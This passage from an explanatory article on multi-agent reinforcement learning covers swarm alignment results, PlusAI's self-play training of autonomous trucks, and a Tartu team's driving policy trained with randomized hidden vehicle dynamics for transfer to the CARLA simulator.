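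The swarm result is furthest from a working product. On every surface the researchers tried, the agents' alignment exceeded 0.9, where 1 means they all point the same way. But these agents are moving points, and the researchers leave physical collisions for future work.

Independent self-play may be closer to use on real roads. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using it to train autonomous trucks for rare, dangerous combinations of events. This is the company's own account, and it does not measure how much self-play improves safety.

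Sisask and colleagues plan to run their policy on a real car in Tartu, so they trained it on a map of the city's 436 km of lanes. During training, they randomly varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, and hid these settings from the policy. Without this variation, their models made no meaningful progress even in the CARLA simulator, where cars respond to the controls in a more complicated way than in training.
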